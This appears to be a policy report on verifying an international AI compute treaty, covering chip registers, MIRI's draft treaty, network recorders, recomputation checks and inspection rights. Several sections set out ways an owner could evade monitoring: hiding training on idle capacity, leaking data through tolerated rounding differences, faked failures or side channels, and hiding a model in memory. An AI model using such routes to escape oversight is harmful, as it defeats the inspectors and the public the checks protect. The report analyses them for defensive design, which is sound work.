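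Suppose a plant makes 600,000 processors a month and reports that 20 per cent fail testing. If the true failure rate is 19 per cent, the owner can divert 6,000 working processors a month by reporting them as scrap. Inspectors could prevent this by counting the rejects and watching their destruction. They could also compare the number of finished chips with deliveries of memory, which come from other companies.

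China is building a separate supply chain for AI chips, which foreign inspectors could monitor only with China's consent. That supply chain is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it is short of memory chips.

Factory monitoring would also cover most computing power quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, chips made in the first two years of monitoring would provide about 84 per cent of all computing power sold by then. Scher and colleagues object that chips made before monitoring began would still be dangerous, because the number available for a secret project matters more than the older chips' share of the world total.

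### The MIRI plan to move chips into monitored buildings

Their draft would therefore require states to find existing chips as well. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed, and require approval for those above 10^22. Every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

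The threshold of 16 comes from the time needed to break the rules. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at low precision. If training uses half of that, 16 chips reach 10^22 operations in

10^22 / (16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 625,000 seconds

or about a week. Reaching 10^24 takes two years. The table gives the time for larger clusters and Scher and colleagues' judgement of how easily authorities could find them.

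| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips, if all are H100s | Time to 10^24 operations | Ease of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | About 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | May be quite difficult |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Challenging |

Large data centres would stay where they are, with monitors added. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to a shared facility, but could keep ownership and use them remotely. Each government would do most of the searching in its own country, using sales records, compulsory reporting and police powers. Foreign inspectors would accompany transfers, check samples of the sales records, interview technicians and request challenge inspections. They would install cameras at the declared sites and, as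 Scher and Thiergart suggest, could watch the gates. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, a site with 100,000 chips would swap about nine a week, few enough to check each removal individually.

The draft treaty gives states 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster, but its implementation plan allows two years to find all clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A government could search honestly and still miss the treaty deadline, so negotiators would need either a later deadline for small clusters or a higher size threshold.

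A higher threshold would be easier to enforce but would leave more room for cheating. Even under the draft's threshold, a state could place 16 chips at each of 63 sites, or 1,008 in all. If the chips worked together as well as a single cluster, they would reach the banned level in about 12 days, and at a tenth of that efficiency, in four months. The draft forbids connecting small clusters, but inspectors would first have to find them. Better algorithms would also make the threshold less useful. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after two years, fewer than two H100s could do the work that once took 16. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict AI research as well, which many people who might accept chip inspections would oppose.

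The plan would burden many ordinary businesses. Chip owners could keep running existing AI models, but a hospital or bank that keeps 20 chips on its premises to protect its data would have to send them to a monitored site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan would harm industry and financial markets, sacrifice some useful AI and risk leaking secrets. They think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies these drawbacks, so someone who considers the danger much smaller will probably find the plan disproportionate. They also accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

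Better hardware might make some of this unnecessary. Scher and colleagues think chips that authorities could monitor securely from a distance might be ready after two to five years of development. Until then, they think the only workable alternative to centralisation is destroying the existing chips.

### Chips compared with missiles and fissile material

Like AI chips, fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon) is small and has civilian uses, so it is a closer comparison than missiles.

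| | Long-range missiles | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number or amount | Hundreds deployed by each side under New START | Tonnes, divided into many containers | About 20 million produced |
| Size | Often 10 to 20 metres long | A few kilograms can make a weapon | Fits in a hand |
| Signs from outside | Large canisters, launchers and bases | Radiation, though weak from uranium | Heat and power use when running, almost nothing when off |
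| Civilian use | Very little, apart from space launchers | Power stations and research reactors | Most use is civilian |
| Amount that matters | From one to dozens | Enough for one weapon | Usually thousands of chips |

Chips are harder to detect individually than either of the others, but inspectors can tolerate far more of them going missing. Chips also lose their usefulness much faster. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while companies typically replace AI chips after a few years. If inspectors controlled new production, a hidden stock of old chips would gradually become less useful as chips failed or fell behind newer ones, unless better algorithms reduced the number needed faster than the stock declined.

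## Checking what AI chips compute

A complete register of chips would show how fast a state could compute, but not what it was computing. A state can use the same 10,000 chips to train a forbidden model one month and answer customers' questions the next. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that a treaty can limit either processing speed or the total number of operations. Inspectors can estimate speed from a chip count, but to check the total they have to know what the chips ran and for how long.

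What inspectors need to confirm about the workload, the computation a chip or data centre is running, depends on what the owner claims.

| Owner's claim | Possible check | How an owner could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are off | Meter and seal the power supply | Use a hidden supply |
| The chips only serve users (inference) | Limit the speed of links between chips, watch power use | Train slowly over the permitted links |
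| This training run is the real one | Re-run parts of it and compare the results | Declare one real run and omit another |
| No large run is hidden | Account for all the chips' working time | Fit extra work in beside the declared work |

The second claim is hard to check because most chips that can run a finished model can also train a new one. Large training runs need chips to exchange a lot of data, so inspectors could check that the links between chips are slow enough to hinder training. But MIRI warns that such indirect checks are hard to make reliable against someone determined to cheat, especially as developers get better at spreading training across distant sites.

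The owner could hand over the model and its training data, but it has reasons to refuse. Anyone who copied the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, could run the model without paying to train it. The data might include customers' conversations or military files. Even with the model, inspectors couldn't tell from it alone whether the chips had also trained a second one. Inspectors may also need to keep their tests secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that an owner who saw the test beforehand could train the model to pass it.

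### Recording everything and recomputing a little

In a 2023 paper on monitoring computation, Yonadav Shavit proposed checking training runs by sampling. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory, and the owner would keep enough information to show how each declared run had produced its weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. If a snapshot did not match any declared run, it would reveal a hidden run.

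Shavit's scheme relies on software inside the chip to save true snapshots. Some later designs put the recorder outside, on the network cables. Naci Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft that MIRI published in 2026, describes a full system of this kind:

1. The owner groups its servers inside a guarded perimeter. Every cable that crosses the perimeter passes through a recording device.
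2. The device divides the traffic into segments, computes a hash of each and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. As with the proposed warhead records, a hash commits the owner to the data without revealing them.
3. The owner keeps the traffic and a record of the model, software and settings that produced each part.
4. Days or months later, the inspectors pick hashes at random.
5. The owner delivers the matching data and the model to an isolated room of computers. The computers recompute the hashes to check that nobody has changed the data.
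6. They run the declared computation again and compare the result with the recorded output. They can also check whether the model is a permitted one.
7. Both sides receive a verdict of match or mismatch. After a mismatch, the room could also release the hashes of the suspect data, but not the data.

The recording device belongs to the inspectors, so the owner will worry that it sends out more than hashes. A splitter made of fused glass fibres gives the owner a copy of everything the device sends, and the owner recomputes the hashes to check that they match. The splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can examine it under a microscope.

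The isolated room takes in secret data and releases only a simple answer, as an information barrier does for warheads. Cankaya proposes putting at least three separate computer clusters in it, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All three would receive the same data, and the room would release a verdict only if their results matched. One side could block an unwelcome verdict by making its own cluster give a different result, but any mismatch would trigger an investigation.

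For the same task, Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre, which could be a single neutral facility that both sides oversee. One facility is easier to guard than a room at every site, but owners would have to send their models and data there. Cankaya's design keeps the models and data on the owner's premises, but there are many more rooms from which they could leak.

| Stage | What can fail | Possible remedy |
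|---|---|---|
| Committing to a record | The record omits chips at another site | Chip register and searches for hidden sites |
| Recording traffic | Data leave by a link without a recorder | Guards, cable checks, radio sensors |
| Choosing segments | The sample misses the false ones | More checks, chosen at random |
| Recomputing | Honest arithmetic gives a different answer | Record the conditions that affect rounding |
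| Releasing the verdict | A deliberate fault passes on information | Fixed format and a limit on faults |

Recomputation cannot deal with the first failure at all, because unregistered chips in another building leave no segments to check.

### A false record worked through

Suppose an owner declares that 10,000 H100s served customers for 90 days, but the chips also trained a model with 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. At the speed assumed earlier, the training would occupy every chip for about 28 hours, or 1.3 per cent of the 90 days. The owner falsifies records of customer requests to account for this time.

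If a share p of the segments is false and each check exposes a false segment, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Segments checked | Chance of finding a false one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 48% |
| 100 | 73% |
| 231 | 95% |
| 500 | 99.8% |

The size of the segments barely affects the number of checks, but it greatly affects how much computing inspectors must repeat. If each segment covered an hour at the whole site, inspectors would have to repeat about a tenth of everything the site did, which would take roughly 1,000 chips running for 90 days. If each segment covered one minute on one eight-chip server, they could do all 231 checks on a similar server in under four hours.

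Spreading the hidden run thinly over many servers doesn't help the owner if it still replaces whole segments, because the share of false segments is still 1.3 per cent. The owner would do better to keep every record true and run the hidden work on spare capacity, since chips that serve customers are often partly idle, for example at night. The recomputed answers would then match the records every time.

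Inspectors would have to show that the declared work accounted for nearly all the computing the chips had done. They could estimate the total from power use, but an estimate with an error of 5 per cent could not rule out an undeclared run that used 1.3 per cent of the total.

### When honest arithmetic gives different answers

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An AI chip divides its sums among many parallel units, and the order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip is handling together.

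*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose its most likely next word. Inspectors who demanded an exact match would therefore raise many false alarms.

Karvonen and colleagues instead measure how far an output differs from what a trusted copy of the model would produce using the same random numbers. Over 98 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words) matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method could distinguish almost perfectly between an honest provider and one that had compressed the model's weights to four bits each. It did less well when honest providers used two types of chip. With one model, the extra variation made it hard to detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its words.

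If inspectors tolerate small differences, an owner can use them to hide a message. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get past this kind of check. A site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then smuggle out

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

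That is enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. The figure is a worst case because it assumes the chips work at full capacity and the owner controls every output.

An exact match would close this gap. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that repeated runs agreed to the last bit if the chip type, software, number format, division of work and batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were a few routines in which parallel units add their results in whatever order they finish. Most of the conditions for an exact match rarely change during normal service, so the owner would mainly have to log the batch size at each step.

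Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts the exact results that several types of Nvidia chip will produce. In one test it reproduced a full pass through a model with 4 billion weights. Inspectors could therefore check a result without owning the same chips, although the program is not yet optimised for speed.

Exact rounding might also expose hidden work. If the owner added an undeclared request to a batch, the larger batch would often change the rounding of the declared answers. But in Cankaya's measurements, batch size stopped affecting how the chips processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. When the model was writing its answer, neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results. An owner could choose those conditions to hide extra requests.

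These experiments tested inference, but many proposed rules concern training. In training, many chips constantly exchange results, so Cankaya's system would need either a perimeter around the whole training cluster or recorders on the much faster cables inside it.

### Getting results past the recorder

A hidden workload is of little use to the owner until its results leave the perimeter. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would compute hashes of the traffic, overwrite spare fields that could carry a message, and send the data on at fixed times so that its timing carried no information. Both sides would contribute to the random numbers the device used, so neither could choose them to send a signal.

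The owner could still fake equipment failures and encode a message in the moment each answer breaks off. A group of 200,000 chips normally has about 96 failures a day. At that rate, the owner could send roughly 1,250 bits a day, about as much as a short text message.

Data could bypass the device through radio signals or tiny changes in power use. Cankaya thinks inspectors could hold such leaks below a few thousand bits a second with filters, shielding and jamming, but could not eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send out, while a page of text would take about 16 seconds. The system could therefore keep a secretly trained model from getting out much more reliably than it could stop the owner from secretly asking a model for a short plan or a piece of code.

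A trapped model might still be on the machines when the owner ends the agreement and sends the inspectors home. To prevent this, Cankaya suggests occasionally filling the machines' memory with random data and asking for unpredictable parts of it back. If all the data are there, the memory has no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that the check would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. Engineers have only begun to test it.

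### When the owner is a state and holds the chips

Recorders would matter less if inspectors could trust a chip's reports about its own work. Current chips have some of the necessary features. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, confidential computing isolates a computation in a protected part of the chip and lets outsiders check which code is running there. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support it.

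The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated how several organisations can inspect a program together and then run it on each other's private data. Harack thinks this approach could work at scale today for commercial models. But the industry did not design confidential computing to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

A state that holds the chips can practise attacking them in a laboratory for years, and with a stolen key it could forge reports of both a chip's identity and its work. China would have to trust that American chips contained no backdoor. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no circuits and would be almost impossible for inspectors to detect, even with an electron microscope.

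Cankaya concludes that researchers should largely stop trying to build advanced processors that two rival states would both trust. Baker and colleagues still want better security inside chips, because it could eventually give inspectors the most detailed view and the smallest margin of error. Their approach would take longer, since chip makers would have to adopt new designs and owners might have to replace existing chips.

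The objection rules out a treaty between rivals that relies only on what today's chips report. It is much weaker against outside recording, because the owner gains nothing from a chip's false report if recomputation exposes it. But outside recording requires the inspectors to secure the building. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the recorders' cabling and everyone who enters, which is closer to the permanent American presence at Votkinsk than to a 24-hour visit.

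### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", or ways to detect violations. Ideally, each could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their activity for confidential analysis | A state may break them |
| Network recorders | Devices capture data moving between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
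| Physical sensors | Power and other readings show whether declared work accounts for the total | Needs trusted computers and better models of power use |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations privately | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

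If the six layers were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch 98 per cent. A small, loyal team could defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the informants together, though Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent. If those three layers always succeeded or failed together, the share of violations caught would fall to 94 per cent, and much further if the technical layers were not ready.

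Baker and colleagues judge that they are not. States could start using the personnel layers with relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. Cheats could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. This assessment comes from existing literature and 18 expert interviews, not from trials of the layers.

Researchers are now working on the sensor layer. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) concerns physical signals that could identify a workload, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) concerns the electric current that chips draw. The second paper cites recordings from Nvidia's H200 chips in which researchers hid periods of training within work declared as serving customers. This is a more realistic test than telling ordinary training from ordinary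 serving, because a cheat would try to make the two look alike.

### What exists and what is still a design

Several parts of the system work separately, but nobody has yet combined them. Companies already use network recorders for other purposes. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for instance, installed 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its traffic. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by the engineering firm Amodo Design, reports benchmarks of hashing on different types of processor.

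| Part | State in late 2026 | Measurement or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder that neither side has to trust | Design and software simulation | A small team could build a demonstration in a few months |
| Approximate recomputation | Working software | Over 98% of tokens match |
| Exact recomputation | Prototype for a small model | Every bit matches |
| Mutually verified data centre | Design | Part of a system that could be ready within a few years |

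The simulated recorder handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries up to 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues expect specialised hardware to close that gap, since engineers have already built similar devices that run at full speed.

The recorders would probably be cheap compared with the data centre. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that recorders covering only the links to the outside world would have an initial cost of less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's. Covering the internal cables would cost an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. These figures exclude the cost of the guards and the isolated room.

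Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace that room. The owner would prove mathematically that a declared model produced an output, without sharing the model. In one system, a single A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues consider current methods impractical, because proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take about 18 days. Cankaya is more optimistic because inspectors check an answer after it is complete, so one pass can cover all its tokens.

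On that basis, 100 chips could produce nearly 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.03 per cent of that day's requests were false. However, the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, which does not exactly reproduce the rounding of AI chips.

Harack and colleagues forecast that rules on data-centre computation could become verifiable after a few years of serious effort. Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy in weeks or months, but that is a design requirement, not a forecast, and it excludes the time needed to develop the system and have specialists test it by attacking it.

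The two sides would also have to agree on what to do about a mismatch, which could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. If inspectors made 10,000 checks a day and one in 100,000 failed without any cheating, they would get a false alarm about every ten days. Cankaya says the two sides need an agreed procedure for investigating such failures, but leaves the steps to be worked out.

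## The inspection rights an agreement on AI hardware would need

Inspectors would need the right to enter a building before they could count its chips or attach a recorder to a cable. No government has yet agreed to grant that right for AI, so the possible terms have to come from researchers' proposals and older treaties.

MIRI's draft treaty, written by Scher and colleagues, contains the fullest set of terms. A technical body would run the inspections, under an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) works out how inspectors could check a register of AI chips using methods that states had already accepted for nuclear weapons. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, held a two-day research sprint that produced several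 short papers on AI inspections. One of them, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), proposes a new international inspectorate that would respond automatically to signs of cheating.

| Right or protection | What could go wrong without it | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Visit undeclared sites | A state trains a model next door to the declared site | Scher and colleagues, Baker |
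| Start a visit without an accusation | Nobody dares to accuse a powerful state or its ally | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
| Freeze the site at short notice | The owner removes chips or deletes the workload | Scher and colleagues, for people and vehicles only |
| Make enough visits | The owner waits until the quota runs out | Scher and colleagues |
| Open servers and storerooms | Replica servers pass as real ones | Baker |
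| Use instruments and read records | Inspectors see only running machines | Scher and colleagues |
| Interview staff | A small project leaves too few physical traces | Scher and colleagues, Baker |
| Shield weights and customer data | Honest owners refuse access | Daley |
| Penalise refusal | The owner locks the door and waits | Scher and colleagues, Daley |

### Which sites, and what starts a visit

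The IAEA's standard agreements once concentrated on declared nuclear facilities. According to Baker, experts think the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find any secret facilities. Iraq then ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to those the inspectors were visiting. An AI agreement would therefore need to give inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites from the start.

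MIRI's draft provides for continuous monitoring at declared sites and challenge inspections at suspected ones. If a state spread its chips over too many sites to monitor, the technical body could require it to merge some of them. However, sites that matter to national security could rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. Intelligence agencies would probably insist on this exception, but a government planning to cheat would have a strong reason to use one of those sites. To prevent that, the automated methods would have to work almost as well as full access, and they do not yet.

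Under MIRI's draft agreement (Scher and colleagues), any member could request a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. MIRI's procedure would work better against other countries than against the United States and China, the two that lead in AI.

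Even the Convention's rule depends on one state's willingness to accuse another, and no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would instead collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with readings that companies volunteer. An anomaly in the data would trigger an inspection without anyone having to make an accusation.

The difficulty is false alarms. If the network took one reading a week from each of 1,000 data centres, and one in 1,000 readings from compliant data centres looked suspicious, it would raise about 52 false alarms a year. If half the data centres were in the United States, about 26 of those alarms would occur there, but MIRI's draft allows only 20 challenge inspections per country each year. An alarm could first trigger a request for records, with a visit only if the records didn't explain it.

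### A freeze that covers data

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours after the Council calls for a challenge inspection. Until the inspectors enter, officials can watch the site and check people and vehicles leaving it. That should prevent an owner from moving out 10,000 chips, which would fill about 1,250 servers.

It would do little to keep data from leaving. At 100 billion bits a second, a single network cable could carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in 80 seconds, and more than 1,000 such models in 24 hours. An administrator in another country could delete the originals.

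A freeze on data would need at least four rules, starting when the owner receives notice:

- The owner keeps all logs and stored data, and saves a snapshot of whatever the chips are running.
- A recorder copies outgoing traffic, or the owner cuts the connection.
- Remote administrators lose the power to delete or move anything.
- The company preserves matching records at its other sites, including those abroad.

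Cutting the connection would be the surest way to stop a transfer, but it could disconnect a hospital that rents computers at the site. Recording the traffic would be less disruptive.

An owner could still break the rules in the first 80 seconds. At a declared site with network recorders, inspectors would already have hashes of earlier traffic, so an owner who deleted the matching data could not produce it on request. Inspectors would have no such hashes for an undeclared site, but the unregistered chips there would themselves be a violation, and chips are much harder to remove than data. The freeze on data matters most where the chips are lawful and inspectors have no independent record of what the chips ran.

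### How many visits, and what inspectors may open

The limit of 20 challenge inspections a year matches the INF Treaty's early quota for short-notice inspections. Monitoring at declared sites would not count towards the limit.

Routine sampling might take less work than one would expect from the number of chips. Baker estimated that with 2.5 billion AI chips in the world, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 a year for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a serious violation. But manufacturers have made only about 20 million so far. If 10,000 of those were missing from their declared locations, inspectors sampling from the whole register would need to check about 4,600 for the same chance of finding that at least one was missing. If 100,000 were missing, they would need to check about 460. For comparison, the IAEA verified about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020.

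The inspections would also interrupt some work. Baker estimated the loss at 0.006 per cent of the world's economic output, about three times his estimate for nuclear inspections. He deliberately made the AI figure pessimistic by treating the world economy as if it consisted entirely of AI chips, and he warned that all these calculations were extremely rough.

Inspectors would need access to more than the server racks. Baker would have them check rooms that supposedly contain no chips, compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and watch the doors of unsearched rooms so staff could not move servers out.

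He also suggests making each site keep newly delivered chips for a minimum period. Without that rule, an operator could claim to have just transferred the chips inspectors wanted to see. MIRI's requirement of 14 days' notice before any transfer would make that excuse harder to use.

### Instruments, records and interviews

Without special tools, an inspector standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. MIRI's draft therefore allows cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, monitoring devices on the chips, and repeat runs of declared work.

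MIRI's draft also covers instruments that fail. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This removes the incentive for sabotage that existed under START I, where a dishonest owner could gain from disabling the radiation detectors. But a faulty instrument could shut down an honest business, so the two sides would need a deadline for repairs, like the four hours allowed for CargoScan at Votkinsk.

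For any training run above 10^22 operations, the owner would have to show inspectors all the code and training data. Inspectors could read them on site but not take away data or storage devices. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing. A French company would therefore need both countries' permission for a run that 16 H100s could finish in about a week.

American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects or were working on related ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Interviewing each of them once a year would require about 20 interviews per working day.

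The researcher's own government could supervise the interview. Supervision could protect the researcher from mistreatment or attempted recruitment, but it would make an honest answer more dangerous. The draft therefore offers whistleblowers confidential ways to report, and asylum for them and their families. Companies could not enforce confidentiality agreements against whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues left out financial rewards, partly because states might see them as paying citizens to betray their country.

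### Private buildings and shared servers

A treaty binds states, but private companies own most data centres, so each state would need domestic laws that oblige those companies to admit inspectors. The US Congress passed a similar law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American businesses.

The American Constitution also prohibits unreasonable searches. When the Senate approved the Convention in 1997, it required the government to obtain a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for any challenge inspection that an owner refused. For routine inspections of declared sites, the government needed only an administrative warrant, which is easier to get. If the Senate imposed the same condition on an AI treaty, a judge might not accept an unusual power reading as probable cause. An automatic alarm could then start an inspection that inspectors could not legally complete.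 Applying for the warrant would also use up some of the 24 hours.

According to Baker, states negotiating the IAEA's Additional Protocol were also unsure whether their constitutions would let them provide the access inspectors wanted, and the negotiators narrowed that access.

Governments could avoid some of these problems by licensing large data centres and making inspection a condition of the licence. Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for inspectors working permanently inside private businesses. The nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and meat producers may not slaughter animals without an inspector on site. But these inspectors work for the company's own government, and data centre operators might object more strongly to foreign ones. Licensing also wouldn't give inspectors access to unlicensed buildings.

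Shared data centres raise a further problem, because one company may own the building, another may own the servers, and a third may rent the servers to train a model. The building's owner might not have a key to the servers' locked enclosure, and the server company might be unable to read its customer's encrypted data. Baker reports that the IAEA's negotiators faced a similar problem, and that they gave inspected states a minimum notice period partly because the officials escorting inspectors might not have access to every building.

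An agreement could require each company to write inspection rights into its contracts with the next company in the chain. Inspectors would still have to avoid seeing the work of other customers who used the same servers. MIRI's draft encourages states to keep AI chips apart from other computers, but that would not separate two customers who rent AI chips.

### Keeping weights and customer data secret

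The confidentiality rules in MIRI's draft conflict with each other. Challenge inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to insist on reaching their own conclusions. A company in a third country might reasonably fear that both governments would learn how it trains its models.

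To meet his standard of filterability, Daley would have experts test each monitoring method before anyone used it. They would find out what an adversary could infer by querying it repeatedly or combining its results with other data. The agreement would also limit how long monitors could keep information.

Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptographic proofs could keep inspectors from seeing a model's weights and data. These proofs protect only the information that passes through them, so inspectors on site could still learn something from the building's layout, its power use or the number of staff on the night shift.

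### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley's main objection is that progress on one part of verification can make another part worse. AI is making analysts better at both finding hidden training runs and extracting secrets from data that seem harmless. For example, compliance reports over time could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A state must also consider what a rival might learn from the same records years later, with better tools. It may therefore offer less access just as monitoring improves.

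Reporting monthly totals instead of hourly readings would reveal less about a laboratory's schedule, but 10,000 H100s could pass MIRI's limit in little more than a day, possibly weeks before the next report.

Baker finds more hope in nuclear history. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and states have accepted inspectors and cameras near secret uranium-enrichment centrifuges. He also cites a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated case of the agency disclosing confidential inspection information in almost three decades. This suggests that governments can come to accept inspectors close to their secrets, but it does not resolve Daley's concern about what future AI systems could infer from stored data.

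Daley also points out that a country with a large lead might not want an agreement. If it expected the lead to last, it would lose more from giving its rival early warning than it would gain from receiving such warning itself. His proposal depends on both sides being unsure whether they could stay ahead.

Even if both governments were willing, a limit on training computation would become less useful as algorithms improved. Reasoning models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by doing more computation when they answer a question. The governments would need to revise the agreement regularly, and opponents could use each revision to argue that nobody can verify it.

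To make such arguments easier to settle, Daley proposes that both sides test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. They would agree in advance on the kinds of cheating to test, have other experts reproduce the results, and publish the margins of error. Scientists did similar work for two decades before their ideas went into the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

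### When an owner refuses

MIRI's draft would penalize owners who refuse inspectors at a declared site. If an owner withheld its training data, the technical body could forbid the training run. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

These penalties would mean little to a state hiding an undeclared site. The Council could demand more monitoring of such a state, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. But these decisions require consensus, so the United States and China could each block any decision against itself. If that happens, the draft lets any member with credible evidence act alone. That member would normally try measures such as sanctions first, but as a last resort it could sabotage or bomb the hardware. A dispute between the two leading powers could therefore quickly move outside the Council and become much more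 dangerous.

Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on milder penalties, such as extra inspections or a suspension of access to each other's markets. The response would also have to come quickly, because detection gives no warning if the owner has already trained and copied the model. Under MIRI's draft, a state that asked for an explanation before requesting a challenge inspection could wait five days for an answer and another day for access. In those six days, 10,000 H100s could do about five times the permitted computation.

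START I let either side suspend almost all inspections while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. Negotiators working on AI might want a similar exception, but a party could complete a banned run in even a few days without monitoring.

### Who would do the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 verification mechanisms in treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other under 95 per cent of the mechanisms. In treaties with more members, international bodies carried out the inspections under 47 per cent of the mechanisms. Partly on this basis, the researchers recommend a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, with continuous monitoring as the main method and visits as a backup.

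An inspectorate for AI hardware might struggle to recruit staff. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 or more. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each instead of $130,000 would cost another $37 million a year, which is small compared with the price of a large data centre. Persuading governments to pay international officials that much might be harder than finding the money. However, many of the inspectors would count chips and check seals, which does not require a senior AI engineer.

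*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same database and recommends starting with government oversight of individual laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate for later. Government oversight is easier to begin, but the historical evidence for it is weak. Under the bilateral treaties in the database, states mostly inspected each other, while a government overseeing a laboratory is closer to ordinary regulation. China would have little reason to trust an American inspection of an American company without some access of its own.

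*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores treaties out of 100 for the strength of their verification. START I scored highest, at 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The researchers gave extra weight to deep access and automatic triggers, but they expect deep access to AI systems to be hard to justify. The scores are based on the treaties' written rules and don't measure how many cheats those rules would catch.

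| Proposal | Who would inspect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Either country can block a challenge inspection |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | A new international organisation | False alarms and recruitment |
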